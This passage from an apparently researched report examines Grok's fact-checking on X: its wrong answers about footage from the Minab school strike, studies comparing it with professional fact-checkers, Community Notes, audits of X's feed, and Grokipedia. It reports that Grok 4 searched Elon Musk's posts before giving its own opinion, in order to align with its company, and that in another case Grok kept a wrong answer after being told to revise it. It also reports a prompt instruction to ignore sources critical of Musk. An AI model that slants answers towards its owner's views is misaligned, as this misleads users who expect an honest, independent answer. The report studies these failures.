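There is some evidence that the posts influenced Grok's answers. According to RTÉ, X users were already presenting footage of the school as propaganda when Grok gave the Kabul answer, and the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat found that misinformation on the platform appeared to have shaped that answer. RTVE reports that Grok accepted messages from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence. DW's *Fact check* (2026) quotes a viral post that wrongly gave Peshawar as the location, and notes that Grok made the same mistake.

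The languages also fit this explanation. EFE, RTVE and 3Cat, which work mainly in Spanish or Catalan, encountered the Kabul answer, while the German fact-checks concern Peshawar. Grok may have read different false posts in each language. But the wording of a question can also change how a model interprets an image. In another case, Grok misidentified an AI-generated video of missiles raining down. It told users in English that the video showed Iranian strikes on Israel, while in Arabic it connected the video with Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, director of Poynter's media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows based partly on the words in the question.

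A wider set of Grok's errors during the war gives a mixed picture:

| What the footage showed | Grok's wrong answer | Same claim from X users? |
|---|---|---|
| The school in Minab | Peshawar, 2014 | Yes |
| The school in Minab | Kabul, 2021 | Yes |
| Graves in Minab | Jakarta | Yes (Indonesia) |
| A fire in Glasgow | Tel Aviv | Yes |
| Burning drainage canals in Tehran | Los Angeles, 2017 | None reported |
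| A road in Tehran | Italy | None reported |

The Italian answer looks like a simple visual mistake. Grok said it could see Italian flags, and the Iranian flag has the same three colours. The Los Angeles answer is harder to explain, because Grok identified the signs in the video as Persian but said someone had edited them in. It had also found news reports of real strikes on Tehran's oil depots. It apparently kept its first identification despite both the signs and the news, much as some models in the tests by Walters and colleagues kept to outdated facts despite a current page.

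Image recognition can fail in this way on any new event, because the closest match in the model's training data will be an older picture. Peshawar and Kabul are among the best-known attacks on schools in the region, so both a model and a user who doubts the news are likely to guess them. Grok made similar mistakes in 2025, when it dated a new photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza to 2014 and one of a malnourished child there to 2018. RTÉ reports that users then repeated the 2014 date and urged others to flag the real photograph as misinformation. A user whose false post matches Grok's answer may therefore have got the claim from Grok.

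The Guardian reported that Google's chatbot, Gemini, also misjudged the photograph of the graves. Gemini does not use xAI's tool for searching X, so its error is further evidence against blaming X alone. X could still be responsible for both errors, however, because a false claim that starts there can spread to pages that Google indexes.

Grok's own explanations do not establish what caused the confusion, because a model can write a plausible account of how it works without any record of what it did. Grok told one user that it prioritised real-time posts from X. It told RTÉ that it identified images by "pattern recognition from training data" and also looked up discussions on X. In another reply, it attributed the confusion to the video's similarity to footage from Kabul.

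xAI's logs could show what happened. For each reply, researchers would need the time, the version of the model, the thread and images it received, its search queries, and every post or page the tools returned. If Grok named Kabul before it had received any post that mentioned Kabul, the error came from the model. If it had received such posts, xAI could rerun the question many times with and without them. Suppose Grok answered "Kabul" in 60 of 100 runs with the false posts and in 50 of 100 without them. The posts would then have raised the error rate by only ten percentage points, and most of the errors would have happened anyway.

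Outside researchers could do part of this work because Grok's replies on X are public. They could check whether the first user to mention Kabul posted before or after Grok's first Kabul answer. They would have to account for missing posts, since at least one of Grok's wrong answers, about the Glasgow fire, has disappeared from X.

A platform's owner also influences what people post, and so what its chatbot can find. X pays users according to the views, likes and shares their posts attract, which critics say encouraged people to post fake war footage. X announced 90-day suspensions from the payment programme for users who posted AI-generated war videos without disclosing it, and found one man running 31 hacked accounts that posted such videos. On 5 March, X's owner, Elon Musk, encouraged users to check any post with Grok.

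### A Community Note in the war of June 2025

The clearest evidence that text on X can change Grok's answers about a video comes from an earlier war between Israel and Iran. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025. A language model identified nearly 130,000 of about 450,000 posts as being about the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification, including whether videos were real.

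One AI-generated video of a destroyed airport reached 6.8 million views. The man who posted it said it was real and invited people to ask Grok, which contradicted him. Users kept tagging Grok under the video, and it replied 312 times. Some replies denied that the airport had been damaged and others confirmed it, sometimes within the same minute. Different replies placed the airport in Tel Aviv, Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. A false post could have suggested the wrong city, but some replies also claimed that the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

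Before X attached a Community Note correcting the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The note was visible by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40 p.m. Grok used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was not authentic. Its replies became more accurate, although some still said the footage looked real.

This is stronger evidence of cause than anything from Minab, because the video stayed the same and Grok's answers changed within a minute after a known piece of text appeared. Other posts in the thread could have changed too, so it is not a controlled experiment. It is also better evidence about the effect of a correction than about the effect of false posts.

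Accurate reporting did not always help. Grok relied on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN to assess another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Iran had attacked Israel, so the reports made the fake video seem plausible. Even excellent sources returned by a search tool may contain no information about whether a particular video shows the event they cover.

Grok did better on a claim that did not depend on images. A post seen over four million times said that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab found that Grok, in more than 170 replies, consistently said it could not verify the claim.

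A Community Note does not always correct Grok, either. After Grok said the fires in Tehran were in Los Angeles, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told it to "revise your understanding based on the Community Note". Grok said it had checked its sources again and gave the same answer.

### When Grok cited fact-checkers

Factnameh began checking footage from Minab within hours of the strike, and Grok was soon using its work. ASL19 counted three Grok replies mentioning Factnameh on 27 February, 147 on 28 February and 214 on 1 March. By 8 April, when a ceasefire took effect, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, with the school as the main subject. If the early figures are daily totals, as they appear to be, nearly two-thirds of the mentions came in the first two days of the war.

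This is a fast response for a small fact-checker working in Persian, and it shows that Grok did not rely only on rumours. A search tool that covers live posts could find a new fact-check sooner than one that relies on a crawler visiting the fact-checker's website. Still, Factnameh reached only a tiny part of Grok's audience. It had 147 mentions on 28 February, while users mentioned Grok 1.8 million times that day, although many of those mentions had nothing to do with the war.

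The counts also do not measure how often a fact-check corrected an answer. A reply could mention Factnameh because the user had named it, and more questions about Iran would have raised the total even if Grok used its sources as before. ASL19 has an interest in showing that Factnameh's work matters, but it has also published a detailed account of Grok's errors on the same footage.

A researcher could measure the effect by comparing Grok's error rates before and after Factnameh published its check of the school video. ASL19 does not give the exact time of publication, so the 15 hours between the strike and the earliest reply it links to do not show how quickly Grok picked up the fact-check. Factnameh spent some of that time checking the footage, and Grok may have cited Factnameh on the school earlier in replies that ASL19 did not link to.

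Fact-checkers can make their work easier for search tools to find by labelling their pages with ClaimReview, a standard format that identifies the claim an article checks and the verdict. They can also make sure that their sites allow AI crawlers. In a global survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they blocked these crawlers, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

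## Grok's fact-checks at scale and audits of X's feed

Journalists picked out Grok's answers about the Minab school because they contained errors, but researchers have also collected large samples of ordinary requests to Grok on X. Other studies measure which posts X's feed promotes, but they are less directly relevant to Grok than they might seem.

### What people ask Grok

For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) randomly sampled Grok's replies from 7 March 2025, when X integrated the chatbot into its threads, to 28 May. They matched 169,137 replies with the posts that had prompted them and used a language model to classify what each user wanted. Users most often wanted general information (36.6%), followed by verification of a claim (17.8%), debate (12.5%) and humour (9.9%). Slightly under half of the prompts were in English.

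The sample contained only one prompt each from most users (76.8%). Bobek and colleagues conclude that most people try Grok once and rarely use it intensively. But their sample covers a small part of all exchanges, so many of these users had probably asked Grok other questions that the sample missed.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tried to count every English-language fact-check request made to Grok or to Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025. Their total differs between versions of the paper. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported an early estimate of almost 1.4 million. The February 2026 version gives 1,671,841, and the newest, released in September 2026 as *Fact-checking using AI*, gives 1,555,275. This report takes the newest version's figures from *Fact-check?*, a study by Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren that cites them.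 The other results from Renault and colleagues come from the February version.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues also hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts that users had asked about. The results changed between versions too:

| Version | Posts rated | Grok agreed with a fact-checker | Fact-checkers agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
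| February 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

In the February version, Grok did significantly worse than the professionals. In the September version, which describes the model as Grok-3, the gap is 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with 188 posts.

The 57.9% figure measures Grok's agreement with individual fact-checkers, and it can't be read as accuracy because they often disagreed about the right verdict. A chatbot that always matched the majority would agree with individual fact-checkers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two fact-checkers call a post false and a third calls it misleading. Only one of the three pairs agrees (33%), but a chatbot that answers "false" agrees with two of the three people (67%). Grok's score suggests that it was about as close to the fact-checkers as they were to one another, and less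 reliable than a majority vote among them.

The February version also tested Grok through xAI's API. The API versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly from the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The bot may have agreed less often because it used a weaker model or different instructions, or because the posts around the question misled it. Tests through the API, including the one on BBC news, could therefore overestimate how well the bot performs.

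Grok and Perplexity's bot agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one called the post true and the other called it false. They disagreed less sharply on the remaining third.

### About half of the questioned posts were true

Wack and Warren collected a newer set of 47,899 requests, a 10% random sample of replies on X in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true". They removed queries about deleted posts and about replies, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify Grok's answers. Grok had called 19,042 of the remaining posts either true or false, and it judged 51.4% of those true. When the researchers asked 1,000 American adults to guess this figure, the median answer was in the 45–54% range.

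Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% of the posts for which the researchers had an answer, and declined to judge another 2.1%. People checked Claude's labels for 100 replies. When both they and Claude had chosen "true" or "false", they almost always agreed. Most disagreements were about whether an answer counted as mixed.

To check Grok's verdicts, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the queries to a Perplexity model that searches the web. Among the claims it could resolve, its ratings matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. It also rated as accurate 100 of 167 claims that Grok had rated mixed, so Grok may have been too cautious about some true claims.

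These rates look much higher than the 52.6% agreement between the two bots in 2025, but most of the difference comes from how agreement was counted. Excluding the milder disagreements in the 2025 data, the bots agreed in at most 79% of cases (52.6 of every 66.2). Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than agreement with a person who has investigated the claim, because both models may rely on the same faulty page.

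By the time the researchers collected the posts in August 2026, 11.5% were no longer available. If people delete false posts more often than true ones, the original share of true posts was lower than 51.4%.

Still, the results make it unlikely that Grok gets most fact-checks badly wrong. They are weaker evidence about cases like Minab. Nearly 90% of the answered queries were about whether a stated fact was true, and only 5% were about whether an image, video or recording was authentic or in its proper context, so Grok could do badly on the latter without much effect on the overall figures. The sample also ended on 28 February, the day the missile hit the school, so it contains almost nothing from the war.

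### Republicans, Democrats and belief in the answers

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity's bot. Renault and colleagues also found that members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and that both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier work with professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people found the same pattern.

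This is evidence against the idea that Grok simply sides with X's owner or its own users. It does not show that Grok is neutral, because users chose which posts to question and may have chosen weaker posts from one party than from the other.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks affected the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A correct answer from Grok may therefore persuade some people less than the same answer from a chatbot without Grok's political associations.

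### The sources Grok names

Only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. Most users therefore could not check what Grok had read.

When Grok does name its sources, they are often mainstream. Alexios Mantzarlis runs a public tracker of the posts that attract the most requests for Grok fact-checks in English. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Grok still relies on mainstream sources that Elon Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. Similarly, the New York Times was Grok's most cited news outlet in the Senate study. But if most answers name no source, a count of named sources can miss much of what influenced Grok, including posts on X.

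Mantzarlis thinks Grok's answers could be useful in bulk, because research suggests they may be right more often than wrong. He strongly advises against relying on a single answer about breaking news, citing false claims Grok spread about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti, and the strikes on Iran.

### Few readers and slow corrections

Grok's replies usually reach very few people. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Four-fifths of the prompts were replies inside existing threads, where few people look. But some of Grok's replies reach more people, and view counts don't include people who see a screenshot. During the war, for example, users cited Grok's wrong answers to attack news organisations.

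Community Notes are far more visible than Grok's answers because X displays them under the post, but they are rarer and slower. In the 2026 sample, contributors had written a note on 15.6% of the posts users asked Grok about, and X displayed a note on 3.3%. Grok gave about 30 answers for every post with a displayed note. It typically replied within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post. Only 5.7% of the displayed notes appeared before the first question.

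Most posts that users ask Grok to check never get a Community Note, and when one does appear, Grok has usually already answered. This limits how often Notes can help Grok, as one did with the fake airport video that DFRLab studied.

Community Notes also cannot confirm that a post is true. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that a post in the sample was not misleading, and raters marked these notes "helpful" more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). But X's rules prevent "not misleading" notes from appearing under posts, a restriction that Wack and Warren found in X's published code. X could therefore display a correction under a post that called the real video from Minab fake, but could not display a confirmation under the video itself.

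Notes can also be wrong. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that led people to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation over a protest video. The video was genuine, and people had shared screenshots of the note before contributors finished rating it.

Some evidence suggests that Grok is replacing Community Notes. According to Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to predict how Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the prediction. Something else could have caused the decline, since the study had no comparable platform as a control. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok prompts were not significantly more or less likely to receive a helpful note, but a comparison between posts would not detect volunteers leaving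 the programme.

If Grok does discourage volunteers from writing Community Notes, it may lose one of its better sources. Indicator found that AI systems were already writing some of the notes, including about 11% of those rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in the first weeks of January 2026. A note that Grok cites as outside evidence could therefore have been written by another language model.

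### What X's feed promotes

X offers two main feeds. "Following" shows posts from the accounts a user follows, with the newest first. "For You" is the work of the feed algorithm, which reorders posts and adds others from accounts the user does not follow. Most audits compare the two with an amplification ratio:

amplification = (share in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

If 10% of the posts in Following and 12% of those in For You are about football, the algorithm amplifies football by 20%.

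The largest study is *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022), by Huszár and colleagues, most of them at Twitter. When Twitter introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological feed. The group had two million active users, according to Scimex's *Twitter algorithms amplify right-wing politics*. The study used this group to measure how much further the algorithm spread politicians' posts. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The gap was widest in Canada, where it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. The researchers found no evidence that it favoured the far left or far right over moderate parties. In the United States, it amplified right-leaning news outlets more than left-leaning ones.

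*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) notes that the same study found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification. Both results can be true because the study counts each person once per party, so a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose the algorithm shows two politicians from the same party to 100 extra people each. The party gains 100 viewers if those are the same people and 200 if they are all different.

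All this happened before Musk bought the company in October 2022, so his ownership cannot explain it. Two later studies measured the feed under Musk. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) had hundreds of American users run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds in the summer of 2023. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) created 1,120 accounts and had GPT-4o operate them for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. The model played 14 invented people with different backgrounds and politics, and chose what each would like, follow or ignore.

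| Type of post | Study | Share of Following feed | Amplification in For You |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Gauthier and colleagues | 14.6% | +19.9% |
| Liberal | Gauthier and colleagues | 32.0% | +3.1% |
| From political activists | Gauthier and colleagues | 21.5% | +27.4% |
| From news organisations | Gauthier and colleagues | 26.7% | −58.1% |
| Right-leaning | Morosini and colleagues | 14.9% | +23.3% |
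| Left-leaning | Morosini and colleagues | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | Morosini and colleagues | 14.0% | +32.3% |
| Toxic | Morosini and colleagues | 3.9% | +39.2% |

Both studies found that the algorithm added roughly three conservative posts per hundred, although one used real people and the other used new accounts run by a model. The loss of news was much larger, at more than 15 posts per hundred, and may matter more to anyone who relies on X to follow events.

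Some effects in the second study differed greatly between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, which the averages don't show. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts by about the same amount for both groups, but it reduced left-leaning posts by 17.0% for right-leaning accounts. It amplified toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts but did not significantly amplify them for right-leaning ones. Changing only an account's apparent age, sex or location had no clear effect on average. Morosini and colleagues note that X may treat new accounts differently from established ones, and that GPT-4o's choices could have influenced what the algorithm showed next.

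Studies that used other test accounts mostly found similar results. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites one that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors. It also cites a study that used 120 test accounts during the 2024 election and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most from being shown to people who did not follow them.

The algorithm tends to promote posts that provoke a reaction, which could explain part of this. In the 2023 data, posts in For You had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in Following. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues found that 62% of the political posts the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards another group, compared with 52% and 38% in a chronological feed. Users did not prefer the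 political posts the algorithm chose. An algorithm can therefore promote divisive posts without anyone at the company intending it to.

Deliberate favouritism is harder to establish. *A Computational Analysis of Potential Algorithmic Bias on Platform X during the 2024 US Election* (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024) found that engagement with Musk's posts rose suddenly around 13 July 2024, with views up 138% and reposts up 238%. X may have changed its algorithm to promote Musk, but 13 July was also the day a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump, so interest in Musk's posts would probably have jumped anyway. Without X's internal records, researchers cannot tell how much of the rise, if any, came from an algorithm change.

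### Changing the feed changes some people's politics

Gauthier and colleagues also randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

Among the 1,206 users who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to For You became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Zelensky positively. On an index of all the political questions, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. The effects seemed to come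 mainly from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Switching from For You to the chronological feed had no significant effect on political views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because For You had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds after they switched. The accounts participants followed support this explanation. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study might also differ from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure.

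### From the feed to Grok's search

These audits recorded the posts that a feed shows to people, while Grok retrieves posts through a search function whose ranking is not public. X has published code for its feed, but without the trained model and the data behind it, outsiders cannot verify how the feed works, let alone infer how search ranks posts. The audits therefore don't show that Grok retrieves 58% fewer posts from news organisations or 20% more from conservatives. The effect on people's opinions does not apply to Grok either, because it was measured in people who spent seven weeks using the feed and choosing whom to follow.

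The feed can still influence Grok's answers by affecting what people ask about. Users mostly tag Grok under posts they have seen, and the algorithm helps choose those posts. Grok then reads the post, and often the argument below it, before search rankings have any effect. If the feed promotes angry political posts, Grok will answer more questions about them. This could be one reason members of both parties so often questioned posts by Republicans, but Republicans may also have posted more claims that seemed doubtful.

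A second route depends on how search ranks posts. Posts that the feed promotes get more views, and so more likes and reposts. If the "Top" order in X's search ranks popular posts higher, as its name suggests, Grok would be more likely to find the posts that the feed promotes. The effect would be smaller when Grok sorts by "Latest" or searches by meaning. X also pays users for popular posts, which gives them a reason to write what the feed promotes. This changes which posts are available for Grok to find, whichever search method it uses.

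So far there is little sign that any of this pulls Grok's answers strongly to the right. Grok often cites mainstream sources, and it rated Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often than Democrats'. In the Japanese election study, access to X barely changed Grok's recommendations. But Grok leaned right on American elections in several tests, and none of those tests isolated the effect of posts on X.

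A direct audit of xAI's tool for searching X could use the same ratio as the feed studies. Researchers would compare the posts the tool returns with all the posts that match the same queries. If news organisations wrote 20% of the matching posts but only 8% of those returned, the search would have reduced their share by 60%. The researchers could then give Grok each set of posts in turn and see whether its answer changed. Programmers can already run the searches, but X holds the full set of matching posts. The results might not apply to the bot that users tag on X, because it matched fact-checkers less well than the programmers' versions did and may also search differently.

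## Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's posts, and Grokipedia as a source

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. They could see this because the Grok app displayed the model's search queries and a summary of its reasoning. No such record is public for Grok's answers about the Minab school.

Simon Willison (2025) published one run in full in *Grok*, an entry on his software blog. He asked Grok, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", which can return only posts from Musk's account. The searches produced 10 web pages and 19 posts. Grok wrote that it was looking at Musk's views "to see if they guide the answer", and replied "Israel".

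Willison was following up a report by the data scientist Jeremy Howard. In Howard's test, 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* notes that users saw the same behaviour in new chats, so nothing earlier in the conversation had prompted it. TechCrunch got similar results on other disputed subjects, including US immigration.

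### When Grok did not consult Musk

Small changes in the question, or simply another run, could produce a different search:

| Question | What Grok looked up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do you support? (Willison) | Musk's posts and his stance | "Israel" |
| The same question (another user) | Grok's own past statements | "Palestine" |
| Whom should one support? (Willison) | Three web searches and two X searches | A long comparison of both sides |

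The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok also left Musk out when asked about the best type of mango. A controversial subject therefore did not always trigger the search, and asking for Grok's own opinion seems to have mattered too.

These are single runs, and nobody published how often Grok searched for Musk across many attempts. They also don't show that Musk's posts caused the answer "Israel", which Grok might have given anyway. As with the false posts about Minab, a researcher could test this by rerunning the question with and without Musk's account in the search. The run without his account would also have to exclude news reports about his views, because Grok looked for those first.

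### The instructions and xAI's explanation

Developers give a chatbot standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question. Willison's saved copy of Grok 4's system prompt does not mention Musk, so it contains no explicit instruction to consult him. For controversial questions that needed a search, xAI told Grok to find "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". xAI also encouraged Grok to search X deeply for particular users' posts.

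The copy of the prompt came from Grok itself, which repeated it on request, and may have been incomplete. Willison also asked for the search tool's instructions and found nothing about Musk there either. xAI published its prompts, but Willison found gaps in these records. Just before Grok 4's release, Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed this partly on an instruction that did not appear in its published prompts.

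Willison's best guess was that Grok, when asked for its opinion, searched for Musk's because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought xAI had probably not intended this. On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company".

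The explanation is consistent with Grok's different responses to "who do you" and "who should one" questions, although xAI had an interest in calling the behaviour an accident. It does not explain why Grok treated agreement with the company as the right way to answer. Its training may have encouraged this, but xAI had published no technical account of the training that outsiders could check.

The instruction about media bias may have contributed to Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described a similar instruction the day before Grok 4's release. Telling a model to distrust opinions in the media and to search X deeply could lead it to a prominent user's posts. But the media bias instruction applied to opinions rather than facts, and later Grok models still cited the New York Times and the BBC heavily.

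### What xAI changed

By 13 July, xAI had written in the prompt that basing Grok's preferences on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that a fix to the model itself was on the way. Two days later xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Willison recorded another case in which Grok had looked up the answer to a question about itself. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. He noted that xAI then told Grok to avoid searching for information about its own identity or preferences, and not to trust outside sources on them.

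*Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces another version of the prompt, which let Grok ignore a user's demand for a particular format when answering a subjective political question. Under that version, Grok would no longer have had to choose between "Israel" and "Palestine" in one word.

A copy of the Grok 4.2 prompt from February 2026 still mentions Musk. When a user wants a personal opinion on a contentious topic "that does not require search", Grok must not search for or rely on Musk's beliefs, xAI's beliefs or its own past answers. It must also avoid endorsing parties and present different perspectives on questions of value. The old lines about stakeholders and media bias are gone. Read literally, the ban doesn't cover a question about this week's fighting, because answering it requires a search. xAI may have changed the wording since, and the bot that users tag on X may have different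 instructions.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the July 2025 test on recent models, so it is unclear how well the changes worked. The closest later study, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), measured Grok's answers instead of its searches. It used 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed their politics before asking about subjects such as abortion. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Training, instructions or searches could each have produced that change.

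### Corpus, ranking and query

An owner's views can enter an answer through the search tool in three ways:

- through the corpus, if the owner influences what people post or adds pages of his own
- through ranking, if the search function places material he favours near the top
- through the query, if the model decides to look for his views

The bias in Grok's search for "from:elonmusk" came from the query itself. Even if X held a balanced range of opinions and ranked them fairly, that query would return only Musk's posts. An audit of X's posts or ranking would therefore have missed the problem, which was obvious from a list of Grok's queries.

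There is less evidence for the other two routes. On the corpus, CJR describes a test that Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute ran before Germany's February 2025 election. Although Musk openly supported the far-right AfD, Grok-2 cited mostly official websites and mainstream news, and Adami found no political pattern in the X posts it cited. This result is mildly reassuring, but it covers only an old model and one election.

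Ranking could have a large effect because Grok may read very few posts. Under the February 2026 prompt, a keyword search of X returns three posts by default, in "Top" order, so moving one post into the top three would change a third of the results. The ranking is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it favours Musk's posts.

xAI can also intervene more directly. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed the change. That instruction told Grok to discard sources for what they said about Musk. Five months later, as far as anyone has shown, Grok went looking for Musk's views without an instruction to do so.

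### How Grok writes an encyclopedia

Grokipedia adds to the corpus on a much larger scale, and it is on the open web, where other companies' search tools can find it. xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk had called "woke". *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Grok writes the articles, partly from Wikipedia's material.

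Grokipedia began with about 885,000 articles and had over 6 million by August 2026, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Readers cannot edit articles directly, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. Grok also proposes changes, and xAI's automated systems accounted for 57.8% of the edit requests in DiResta and Robertson's sample.

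*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that Grokipedia and Wikipedia had 57 websites in common among their top 100 sources. Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia. A larger share of them were academic, government and user-written sites, but a smaller share were reliable by the ratings the study used. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, which is very few for an encyclopedia of its size, but English Wikipedia cited neither.

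The quality of Grokipedia's articles varies widely. In the podcast *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), DiResta calls her own Grokipedia biography "two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane" and says the good part went much deeper than she would expect from Wikipedia. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) also credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details.

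Researchers have also looked for Musk's politics in the articles. Earlier studies, summarised by Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, found that both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in a left-leaning way, but that Grokipedia was modestly further right. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, found a more complicated pattern in the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A classifier estimated whether the author of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals. For the 1,022 politicians with a voting record in Congress, the difference between the two encyclopedias was roughly:

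shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

Ideology is scored from votes in Congress, with negative scores for liberals and positive scores for conservatives. Grokipedia shifts a conservative at +0.5 to the right by about 0.18 and a liberal at −0.5 to the left by about 0.05, and the shift is zero at about −0.3. It therefore exaggerates differences between politicians and tilts somewhat to the right, since even a politician at zero moves right.

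If Grok were promoting Musk's candidates, Republicans whose races received money from his America PAC should have moved further right than other Republicans. The 27 in the study shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. This difference could easily be due to chance. The classifier also cannot reliably distinguish a description of conservative views from support for them.

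### Grokipedia in other companies' answers

In January 2026, the Guardian found that GPT-5.2 was citing Grokipedia. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, the subjects included the Iranian government's links to the telecoms company MTN-Irancell and the British historian Richard Evans, who had served as an expert witness. Both subjects are fairly obscure, so there may be few other articles as long and detailed as Grokipedia's.

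ChatGPT links to its sources, as OpenAI points out, so the reader can see that a claim came from Grokipedia. But the reader has to open the Grokipedia article and check its references to find out what the claim is based on. DiResta warns that a claim from InfoWars could reach a ChatGPT user this way, with another AI's encyclopedia as the visible source.

The marketing software company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems by March 2026, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, 70 times as many, so Grokipedia probably has little influence on a typical answer. Still, xAI's material was reaching people who had chosen a competitor's assistant, and this required no deal between the companies.

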